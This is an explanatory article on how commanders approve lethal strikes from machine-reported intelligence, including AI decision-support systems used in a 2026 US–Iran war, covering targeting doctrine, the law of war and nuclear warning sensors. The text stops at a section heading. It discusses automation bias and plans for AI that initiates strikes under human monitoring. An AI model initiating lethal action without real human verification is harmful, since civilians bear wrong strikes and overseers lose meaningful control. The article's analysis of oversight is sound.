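# Human authorisation of lethal strikes based on machine-reported intelligence

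## Who reports, who approves, and what counts as an independent check

Before armed forces attack a person, place or object, someone with the proper authority normally has to approve the strike. That person seldom sees the target and relies on a description from a junior officer, a radar, a database or, increasingly, an AI system that sorts surveillance data and proposes what to hit. Human authorisation of lethal strikes based on machine-reported intelligence means approving a strike on the basis of such a description, and how much checking should come first is an open question.

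The *approver* is the person with authority to order or permit a strike. The *reporter* is whoever or whatever supplies the claim about the target, such as a sergeant with binoculars or a piece of software. A *nomination* is a proposal to strike something and the evidence offered for it. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. One example is the US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the system helped generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

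### From collection to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine of the US armed forces, is the most detailed public account of how a nomination becomes a strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries reporting by Bloomberg News, mentions revisions in September 2024 and April 2026, neither of them public. The outline of the process is probably the same, but some of the details may have changed.

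In an invented case, an analyst believes an armed group stores rockets in a walled compound at the edge of a town. The process starts before anyone has noticed the compound, when the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as identifying one, and which decisions subordinates may take. Drone video and intercepted calls then draw the analyst's attention to the compound. The analyst opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information, and once the folder meets a quality standard, the compound goes on a list of candidate targets.

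The next step may be vetting, in which agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency examine the candidate target. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, describes the agencies voting and advising on each target, but vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers easy to mischaracterise or possibly also in civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander can proceed despite an unfavourable answer. The agencies' replies are meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

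In the next step, validation, a board asks whether attacking the compound would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Military lawyers advise at this and later stages. The law also requires feasible precautions, meaning steps to spare civilians that are practically possible in the circumstances, including verifying the target. If the compound passes, it goes on either the list of targets open to attack or a second list of targets that commanders may attack only under certain conditions.

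A separate no-strike list records what forces must not attack. In the Joint Staff briefing, its categories include schools, hospitals, places of worship and facilities whose function is unknown. In principle, then, a building is protected if nobody knows what it is for, but only if somebody records its function as unknown. An analyst who is confidently wrong about the compound will not do that.

Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The briefing reduces this to five questions: whether the attacker can positively identify the object; whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects; whether another weapon or method would spare them; if not, how many civilians would probably be hurt; and whether that harm is excessive relative to the military gain or requires a decision higher up. The briefing defines *positive identification* as "reasonable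 certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. The 2018 definition omits the phrase about certainty and instead lists methods, such as visual recognition and electronic identification, and neither definition gives a numerical threshold.

The estimate does little to check whether the nominated target has been identified correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which reissued the rules for these estimates, reworded the first question to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. The analyst therefore largely assumes that the compound is a rocket store and calculates who might die nearby. If the compound is something else, the estimate can be wrong even when the calculation is flawless.

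Staff now condense the folders on the compound and the other targets into short briefs and rank the targets for the available aircraft and weapons. They put the draft list before the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it. After orders go out, the unit assigned to the strike locates the compound again, confirms what it is, keeps it under watch and attacks. The unit must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the compound is not a lawful target. Analysts assess the damage afterwards.

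All of that describes a planned target. A *dynamic target* is one that forces find or change during operations, with little time for review. In Lawfare's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, a former US Navy lawyer who advised on such strikes says dynamic targeting allows minutes or hours, while planned targeting allows weeks or months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of rigour in both cases but accept less detail about a dynamic target. They also note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out almost the whole sequence, from finding the target to assessing the result. The reporter, the checker and the shooter may then all be the same crew looking at the same screen. Several reviews of US air strikes, summarised in the Lawfare piece, found that mistakes that killed civilians were more likely in dynamic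 and self-defence strikes than in planned ones.

### Who holds the authority, and who keeps the responsibility

The president and the secretary of defense pass authority down to the joint force commander, who may validate targets and approve the target list or delegate either task. Under the 2015 instruction, each operation has a cut-off value for expected civilian casualties. A strike expected to exceed it must be referred to the secretary of defense or the president, unless the rules of engagement delegate that decision. Washington normally sets the cut-off, but the commander responsible for the region can set it if Washington doesn't.

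For fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority to approve strikes to whichever post has the best information and a direct line to the crews, because the answer to a request that goes up three levels may come too late.

A strike goes to a more senior approver mainly when the estimate of civilian harm is high, and the people who make that estimate largely accept the target's identification without checking it. If analysts wrongly label a building as military and it has few civilian neighbours, the estimate will be low and the decision will stay at the lower level. The error can therefore keep the case from people who might have questioned it.

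A commander can delegate the checking of targets and the authority to do it, but armed forces generally hold that the commander remains responsible. Under the doctrine, the joint force commander is "ultimately responsible" for validating targets, whoever runs the board. The reason is practical as well as moral. The commander, not the checkers, decides who does the checking, how many nominations each checker handles, how long they get and what happens when one of them has doubts. If delegation also transferred responsibility, a commander could become less responsible by asking fewer questions.

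People further down the chain are still responsible. The Joint Staff briefing assigns the duty of positive identification to commanders, observers, weapons operators, intelligence analysts and targeting staff. This is sensible, but each may assume that someone else has made the identification. A decision-support system adds another source of reports to the chain, but it cannot be held accountable for what it reports.

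With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each strike, so no strike takes place if the person does nothing. With a *human on the loop*, the machine can start a strike, which goes ahead unless the person monitoring it intervenes. According to NDTV, the April 2026 doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and envisages moving towards systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied to the same report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

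The phrases are a poor guide to how good the decision is. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the targeting process from AI that controls it. That distinction is harder to make at high speed. The same article quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces, using AI, struck 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Many people must have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets well beforehand, so the average doesn't show how long any single approver had. But it does explain the concern that Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics argued that AI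 targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

There is also a fair case for using software to read intelligence. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that reads everything might find the one report showing that a compound is harmless. That depends on what people ask it to look for and how they check what it finds.

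### Four ways to check a nomination

An *independent check* tests a claim using other data, another method or another person's judgement, so that the result could be different if the reporter is wrong. One way to apply this definition is to ask whether the check would have gone differently if the compound really belonged to a grain merchant.

Rereading the report is useful for catching a mistyped coordinate, a missing date or two paragraphs that contradict each other, but it is not an independent check. If an analyst has mistaken a grain store for a rocket store, the report can still be perfectly consistent, and additional readers will not find the mistake by rereading it.

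Asking the reporter again is a slightly better check. People correct slips when prompted, and a conscientious analyst may re-examine the compound, which amounts to new data. If the analyst only consults the same notes, the second answer just repeats the first. Likewise, when software gives the same answer twice from the same data, the approver learns that it is consistent, not that it is right. The repetition can even do harm by making the approver feel surer, particularly given *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag.

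Most people take confirmation to mean consulting a different source. Such a check can be fully independent, but whether it is depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of intelligence came from, when someone collected it and what has happened to it since. Suppose the analyst looks the compound up in a second database, which also lists it as a rocket store, but that entry was copied from the first database three years ago. The two databases then hold records of the same observation. A mistake that a report and its check both take from the same source or assumption is a *shared error*, and people who count confirmations without tracing their origins will miss it. An intercepted call about rockets behind the wall would be better evidence, unless that call was what first drew the analyst to the compound.

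The fourth method is to have someone argue the opposite case. In the grain merchant's case, this person would argue that trucks at night, a high wall and men who wave visitors away all fit a grain business. The aim is to counter confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence in favour of what one already believes. Lawfare summarises reviews which found that this bias compounded the gaps in knowledge behind civilian deaths. The opponent usually works from the same folder as the analyst, so the check is independent of the analyst's reasoning but not of the analyst's data. If the data are wrong, the most the opponent can do is name the observation that would settle the matter, such as whether anyone buys flour there, and insist that somebody go and get it. It also helps if the opponent doesn't work for the person who made the nomination.

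So only the last two methods can be independent, and each only under its own condition. By this standard, much of the compound's review before approval was rereading. The board, the lawyer, the damage analyst and the commander each ask a different question and can catch a different kind of fault, but they all rely on the same folder to tell them what the compound is. The stages most likely to bring in new information are vetting by outside agencies, which is optional, and the fresh look just before the attack, which is the most hurried.

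### When the reporter chooses the evidence

When a reporter also selects its own evidence, its report can mislead even if every item in it is true.

Suppose trucks arrive on 60% of nights at a rocket store and on 20% of nights at a grain store. The nomination contains video from three nights, with trucks on all three. If somebody had picked those nights at random, the evidence would be strong. Three out of three is 27 times as likely at a rocket store as at a grain store (0.6³ against 0.2³), so an approver who started at even odds should then be about 96% sure that the site is a rocket store.

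Now suppose that the reporter watched for ten days and attached the three best clips. It would find at least three days with trucks 99% of the time at a rocket store and 32% of the time at a grain store. The ratio drops from 27 to about 3, and the approver should be 75% sure that the building is a rocket store. If the approver instead sees the full record, and trucks came on exactly three of the ten days, the evidence favours a grain store by nearly five to one.

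The clips are identical in all three versions, and authenticating each one would have made no difference. The approver lacked the material from the other seven days. A check on such a reporter must therefore cover everything the reporter processed, not just what it included in the nomination, or use a source the reporter did not select.

Human staff also select what the approver sees. Under the 2018 doctrine, the component that nominates a target also supplies the reasoning that supports it, and component staff write the brief that condenses the folder. Because a summary leaves things out, even an honest brief can give a slanted account. The 2015 instruction requires staff to tell the commander about assumptions, errors, uncertainties and the quality of sources, but that duty covers only the techniques for reducing collateral damage, not the claim that the target is a valid one. A decision-support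 system can search far more material than a person can, so it is more likely to find three suggestive clips, and the approver is less able to review what it passed over.

### What a shared error does to the numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much an independent check can help. Out of 1,000 nominations, 900 are valid and 100 are not. If the check confirms 95% of the valid nominations and wrongly confirms 10% of the invalid ones, 855 valid and 10 invalid nominations pass. The share of wrong targets falls from 10% of all nominations to 1.2% of those that pass.

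That assumes the check's mistakes are independent of the reporter's. Suppose instead that it repeats the reporter's mistake in 80 of the 100 invalid cases, perhaps because both use the same old database. Those 80 pass, and the check wrongly confirms 10% of the other 20, or 2. Now 82 invalid nominations pass along with the 855 valid ones, so 8.8% of the approved targets are wrong. The check still rejects 45 valid targets, but it catches only 18 of the 100 invalid ones.

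A second confirmation makes the contrast starker.

| Checks applied | Valid that pass | Invalid that pass | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One, independent | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| One, sharing 80 mistakes | 855 | 82 | 8.8% |
| Two, independent of the report and of each other | 812 | 1 | 0.12% |
| Two, both sharing the 80 mistakes | 812 | 80 | 9.0% |

Each independent check cuts the error rate roughly tenfold. When the checks share an error, a second check raises the rate slightly, from 8.8% to 9.0%, because it rejects 43 more valid targets and only about two more invalid ones. A third or a tenth check of the same kind would leave the same 80 invalid targets in place.

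Even if the checks shared only 10 of the 100 mistakes, two confirmations would still leave 1.3% of the approved targets wrong, about eleven times the figure for independent checks. An approver who hears "two sources confirm" and multiplies two small error rates together is assuming that the checks are independent, which may not have been tested.

### When to wait

Checking takes time, and time can cost lives too. A simple rule compares the two. Wait for the check if

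q × d × H > C

where q is the chance that the target is invalid, d the chance that the check catches it if so, H the harm of a wrong strike, and C the expected cost of the delay and of valid targets lost. The left side is the harm that the check can be expected to prevent.

In the example, q is 0.10. The independent check catches 90 of the 100 invalid nominations, so d is 0.90, and waiting is worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong strike (H) is more than about 11 times the expected harm from waiting (C). The check with the shared error catches only 18, so d is 0.18, and H must be more than about 56 times C. If an approver has already run that weaker check and has time for one more, running the same kind again is worthwhile only if H is more than about 520 times C, while checking a separate source is worthwhile above about 13 times. The rule therefore helps an approver decide which check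 to wait for, as well as whether to wait.

For a fixed building, C is usually small because the compound will still be there tomorrow. A day's delay uses some hours of drone time and carries some chance that the group moves its rockets. A valid target that the check wrongly rejects can be resubmitted next week with better evidence. C is much larger if the group is about to fire those rockets at a town, so a strike on a fixed target can still be urgent, but someone should have to give the reason for the hurry.

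An incoming missile is the opposite case. Say a warship's radar operators report one, and it might really be an airliner with 200 people aboard. If it is a missile and the crew wait, it kills 30 sailors. Suppose a check that catches 90% of such mistakes would use up all the time there is. If the chance of an airliner is 10%, the check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 lives on average, and waiting costs 0.9 × 30 = 27. The crew should fire. If the chance is 20%, the figures become 36 and 24, and they should wait. The answer flips at about 14%. (If the check takes ten seconds out of four minutes, C is close to nothing and the crew should run it whatever the odds.)

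When C is that high, the best remedy is to do the checking earlier. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that a person set beforehand. Someone has time to test those limits against airline routes and the tracks of friendly aircraft. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise advise coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance.

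The rule compares H with C but doesn't account for who bears them. The people in the compound bear H, while the approver's own troops, and the civilians those troops protect, bear most of C. The approver answers to one of these groups and will probably never meet the other, and the calculation doesn't correct for that. The rule also leaves out the law, which forbids some options whatever the result of the calculation. For example, nobody may attack a place they believe to be civilian, however harmful waiting would be.

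The value of q is rarely known. To estimate it, a force would have to investigate a sample of its approved nominations, including those that drew no complaint. Damage assessment after a strike mainly measures whether the weapon had its intended physical and functional effect, so destroying a grain store can score as well as destroying a rocket store. The reviews that Lawfare summarises all found fault with how the US military investigated claims of civilian casualties, so outside complaints may not fill the gap. The warship's crew needed to know whether q was nearer 10% or 20%, and it is hard to see how they could have found out.

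## What the law of war requires an attacker to verify

The main written rules on checking a target are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. It binds 174 states, including most US allies, but not the United States or Israel. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds every state because states generally follow it and regard it as law. The treaty requires attackers to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify how many sources they need or how sure they must be. Whether a mistaken strike was lawful therefore usually depends on what a reasonable person in the approver's position would have done.

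### The duty to verify and the duty to stop

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything with special protection, such as a hospital (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker therefore has to establish that the walled compound holds rockets now, and a lack of evidence that it is civilian isn't enough. If the group moved out two years ago and a grain merchant moved in, the old use no longer counts.

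The duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as on the person who approves it. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it entered a reservation to limit the duty to commanders of battalions and larger units, but it withdrew the reservation in 2005. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which is influential but not binding, accepts that approvers rely on information from others but says this doesn't reduce their responsibility. It says they must call for more information if they have even slight doubt, and must make "a serious check of its accuracy".

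Some of this work must happen long before anyone nominates a target. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets.

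Even after a strike is approved, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or cannot be attacked without excessive civilian harm. The rule is not limited to any rank, so it applies to the aircrew. Britain declared on ratification that the rule covers only people with the authority and the practical possibility of stopping the attack. The crew don't have to repeat the whole investigation, but they can't disregard what they see. If people are queuing at the compound with empty flour sacks, the crew must hold fire.

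How much an attacker must verify depends on the meaning of "feasible". William Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal service, writes that Britain defined it as what is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and that the US military's legal manual now uses the same definition. His post is part of Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series by lawyers on changes to the manual. Algeria's declaration, in the World Intellectual Property Organization's collection, also refers to the information and means available at the time.

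Under these definitions, a better-equipped force must do more to verify a target. An army with a drone overhead can watch the compound for a day, while a militia with one pair of binoculars may not be able to. The definitions also let an attacker weigh the danger to its own troops, so soldiers under fire from the compound can shoot back without waiting for satellite images.

### Doubt without a fixed percentage

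Under Article 50(1), attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. Article 52(3) also covers doubt about objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using one for military action, attackers must presume that it isn't.

Few lawyers read these articles literally. Some doubt nearly always remains, so a literal reading might rule out almost every attack. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in his contribution to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters never meant every doubt, however slight, to prevent an attack. Britain's manual refers to "substantial doubt". In a manual on air and missile warfare by a group of experts, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances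 hold back.

Schmitt also explains why a single threshold of certainty would work badly. His example is a person with digging tools near a road, who might be about to bury a bomb or be a farmer going to work. How sure a soldier should be depends on what would happen if the soldier waited and who would die if the soldier were wrong. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting lists similar considerations: the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

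A required number of sources would have a different weakness, because a commander could meet it with two copies of the same mistaken record.

Schmitt concludes that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. That is sensible up to a point, but the balance can't be the whole test. Suppose destroying a rocket store would save 30 lives, while bombing a grain store by mistake would kill 10 people. An approver who only compared expected lives would attack whenever the chance of rockets exceeded 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, and so could bomb a building that is probably a grain store. The law can't allow that if it requires a reasonable belief that the target is military. In an earlier proposal with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, which he recalls in the same post, Schmitt said the civilian presumption should hold where most of the evidence points to civilian status, or where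 the officer isn't "fairly confident" of the target. It makes sense to treat that as a minimum and require more certainty when the risk to civilians is high. If the attack would save 10 lives and a mistake would kill 30 people, for example, the same comparison would require a chance of rockets above 75%.

The language of intelligence reports makes this harder. US intelligence standards allow analysts to call something "likely" when they put its probability at only 55%. An approver who takes the word to mean "almost certainly" will have much less doubt than the analyst did.

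A confident error is worse, because the rules on doubt help only if someone has a doubt. If nobody does, the mistake can be found only by carrying out the separate duty to verify.

### Judging an approver who was wrong

Courts judge a mistaken commander on the situation as it appeared at the time. The usual starting point is the Hostages case, which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. One of the defendants, the German general Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his troops to destroy homes and other property across Finnmark in northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the facts, as they appeared to him then, could have led him to conclude honestly that the destruction was necessary.

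The case concerned military necessity and the destruction of property, not the identification of a target. Its emphasis on honesty is also a problem, because a careless approver can still be honest.

The ICTY's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, put more weight on reasonableness. The judges held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and available information, that the person is a combatant. An approver who sincerely believed a foolish report could therefore fail this test despite being honest.

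That still leaves open what counts as available. If it meant only the information an approver already had, they could meet the duty without asking for more. Boothby takes the wider view that decision-makers must consider all relevant information that is *reasonably* available, although he notes that the US manual omits "reasonably". The ICRC commentary's instruction to call for more information also supports the wider view.

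In a hypothetical case, two approvers honestly believe a mistaken report of rockets in the compound, and each approves a strike that kills the grain merchant's workers. The first has a drone free all afternoon and no reason to hurry, but doesn't use it to check. The second sends the drone and asks a separate agency for its records, and both support the report. The first approver probably broke the duty to verify by skipping an easy check, while the second probably met it despite the same result.

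Even the first approver may not be a war criminal. The judges in *Galić* held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Failing, out of habit, to ask for a drone may be negligent, but ignoring an analyst's warning that the record is out of date looks much more like recklessness. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A court can therefore find that a state broke the law without finding any one person guilty.

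### Israel's 2006 judgment on targeted killings

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a challenge by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel to the government's policy of killing suspected militants. The court treated the militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Each case therefore depended on what the individual was doing, and the court neither banned all such killings nor approved them all.

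Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, set conditions for before and after a strike. Beforehand, the army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities. The army bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify carefully when there is doubt. It also may not kill the person if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. Afterwards, a thorough and independent investigation must examine the circumstances of the attack and whether the army identified the right person. Barak added that compensation for harm to an innocent civilian may be appropriate.

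The inquiry after the strike is the most unusual part. A force would also learn from it how often the nominations it approved were wrong, provided the investigators look beyond the original folder.

The scope of the judgment is less clear. The case was about killing chosen individuals, some in places where soldiers might have been able to arrest them. The reasoning on verification applies just as well to a strike on a building, but investigating each strike separately afterwards would be a much larger undertaking in a war with thousands of targets. The judgment binds only Israel.

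### The position of the United States

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. It states its own view of the law in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which until 2023 denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to Boothby, the 2015 edition reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military objects with civilian ones, and that fighters without uniforms might exploit it.

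On 31 July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position. Decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty. She wrote that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they had. A new section of the manual requires feasible precautions to verify a target, such as observing it with surveillance aircraft and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals or when new information arrives.

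Some military lawyers objected. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that the change could endanger both civilians and troops. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also writing in the Articles of War series, complained that under the manual, soldiers must start by treating everything around them as civilian, whereas the Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt.

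The practical change may be smaller than either side suggests. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, points out that even the 2016 edition prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The evidence needed to justify an attack therefore seems about the same under both editions. The new edition changed the starting point, which might make people look harder for mistakes. Voss also notes that the new text requires an "honest and genuine belief" and refers to what is reasonable in the circumstances, but under the heading "Good Faith". Another lawyer, Geoff Corn, has warned that readers could take this as a purely subjective test.

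Two better-known phrases, "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", come from policy. A government can adopt a stricter standard than the law requires and later drop it, as long as its forces still meet the legal minimum.

"Reasonable certainty" comes from rules of engagement and targeting guidance, including the rules card US troops carried in Iraq. "Near certainty" comes from presidential policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. President Obama's 2013 guidance required near certainty that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The first Trump administration loosened the policy in 2017, and the Biden administration tightened it again in 2022. Early in Trump's second term, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that he had relaxed the rules and widened the range of people forces could target.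 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the report.

| Standard | Where it applies | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable belief, after feasible checks | All US attacks, as the Defense Department reads the law | In the 2023 manual, apparently still in force |
| "Reasonable certainty" | Operations whose rules of engagement adopt it | Absent from the 2018 targeting doctrine; no public confirmation for current operations |
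| "Near certainty" | Counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, under the 2013 and 2022 policies | Rules eased under Trump; no public confirmation that the phrase survives |

As of August 2026, the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still referred military lawyers to the manual, and no later revision is known. The April 2026 targeting doctrine that NDTV described remains unpublished. So the legal minimum is fairly clear, but outsiders can't tell which policy standard, if any, governed the strikes on Iran. "Near certainty" was never a general rule for a war of that kind, so its absence wouldn't by itself show that anyone had lowered the standard.

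A standard also depends on the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that Hegseth has weakened legal oversight by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and by abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. If so, a commander could have the same written standard but fewer people willing or able to question a target nomination.

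### Must an attacker also check the AI system?

After a US missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, Gbele argued that the duty to verify should cover the software as well as the target. Identifying a target takes many steps, and a decision-support system may influence several of them. It can spread an old error quickly, encourage automation bias, and give results without showing how it reached them. A commander who checks only the final target nomination therefore hasn't done everything feasible, and must also assess whether the system is accurate and reliable. Gbele accepts that the legal threshold stays the same but says the scope of the duty expands.

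The duty to verify arguably already covers every source of intelligence, including software. The Law of War Manual lets decision-makers use information from "other persons or means", and the ICRC commentary requires a serious check of that information whatever its origin. Commanders have always had to ask whether an informant is lying or a radar has confused one aircraft with another.

This reply is right about the rule, but it doesn't show that testing the software is optional. The US manual treats measures against human bias, such as training and having a team argue the opposite case, as precautions that go beyond the law. Boothby argues instead that if a force knows a bias leads to mistaken targets, and knows that certain measures reduce it, those measures are part of the duty to take feasible precautions. The same reasoning applies to software with known faults, and it needs no new rule.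 But a government that accepts the manual's view of bias could also treat testing AI systems as a matter of policy rather than law.

Testing the system can't replace checking the target. If tests show that 95% of a system's nominations are valid, about 50 of every 1,000 will still be wrong, and the test result doesn't show which ones. A system can also pass its test by copying a database entry perfectly, but if the entry is ten years out of date, the attacker still bombs the wrong building. Knowing the system's weaknesses does help an approver choose the right check. If the system relies on old records, the approver should ask for a new image.

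It is harder to say who must do the testing. An approver with ten minutes can't audit a large AI model. Writing about automated defences against very fast threats, Boothby tentatively suggests that the duty of good faith extends to the people who procure, test, install and monitor such systems. That is a sensible division of labour, but Article 57(2)(a) addresses people who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who tested the software two years earlier did neither. Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software falls into any of these categories. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, concerns weapon systems, so it may not cover such software either. Gbele's argument is most useful here, because everyone in the chain could assume that the testing is somebody else's job.

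An approver can reasonably ask for the results of that testing. Khyati Singh, in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), proposes that operators should be able to explain what data a recommendation rests on, the basic logic behind it, and which things the system can't tell apart, such as a weapon and a shovel. They should also have enough time to make a legal assessment and be free to reject the recommendation. Singh thinks current law leaves nobody clearly accountable when an operator merely endorses the machine's choice. This is a problem in criminal cases, where an approver who trusted an opaque system may have been negligent but not reckless. It is less of a problem for state responsibility, because the state remains responsible under Article 91 if the Protocol binds it.

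Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, makes the stronger claim that systems which generate target profiles prevent operators from understanding the context well enough to judge whether a target is lawful. Villar does not object to systems that only display information for people to assess. But the distinction can depend on what the approver is able to check. An approver who sees only a name, a location and a score can't judge a machine-generated profile properly, so their approval adds very little verification. They may be able to judge it properly if they can open the original video, see its date and order another look.

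AI may also change what counts as feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that fast operations will become normal and that lawyers will then accept less checking as reasonable. But AI could instead lead lawyers to expect more checking. Another contribution to the Articles of War series, on automation, notes that the meaning of "feasible" has developed along with new ways of gathering and combining data. If software can find the latest image of a building in seconds, looking at that image becomes feasible for almost every planned strike.

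The treaty doesn't directly address whether an attacker may justify limited checks by citing a shortage of time that it created itself. Unlike soldiers under fire, a headquarters that decides to hit hundreds of fixed buildings in a day chooses its own pace, and it could often postpone strikes on the doubtful ones. Feasibility depends on humanitarian as well as military considerations, so the attacker would need a military reason for not postponing a particular strike, beyond its software having nominated more targets than its staff could check.

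## Nuclear warning systems: the rule of two kinds of sensor

The US nuclear warning system, unlike the law of war, comes close to having a fixed rule on how many sources a claim needs. Under a practice called *dual phenomenology*, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should both detect an attack before anyone treats the warning as confirmed. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this as a requirement for launching a retaliatory strike. According to Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, the US command in charge of nuclear forces uses the practice to set the threat level of a possible missile launch. The practice governs what warning staff report, but only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no public rule requires the president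 to wait for the second sensor.

### How the two sensors check each other

After a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater described the warning system in detail in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They explained that infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile itself as a solid object. Coastal radars should pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars facing the Arctic should pick up land-based missiles several minutes later.

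A second kind of sensor provides an independent check because whatever causes a false alarm in one kind is unlikely to affect the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile from a submarine. Neither the moon nor a dead rocket has a burning motor, so a satellite that detects exhaust heat should show nothing. Natural phenomena can also look like a launch in infrared, but a radar would find no missile to track.

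The absence of a detection is also evidence. If a working satellite shows no launch, there probably wasn't one, because its sensors watch continuously, the staff know whether the sensors are working, and a ballistic missile can't take off without a hot exhaust.

The two sensors can still share an error if their data pass through the same computer. In 1980 the satellites and coastal radars sent data straight to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command center; and a backup in Maryland. NORAD also analysed the data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three. Duty officers there could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with direct data from some of the sensors, which did much to show that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false.

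When something looked wrong, the posts held a conference call. Calls at the lowest level involved duty officers, the next level brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the highest included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 calls in 1979 about possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. The posts held four second-level calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and had never held one at the highest level.

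### November 1979: a test attack on the live display

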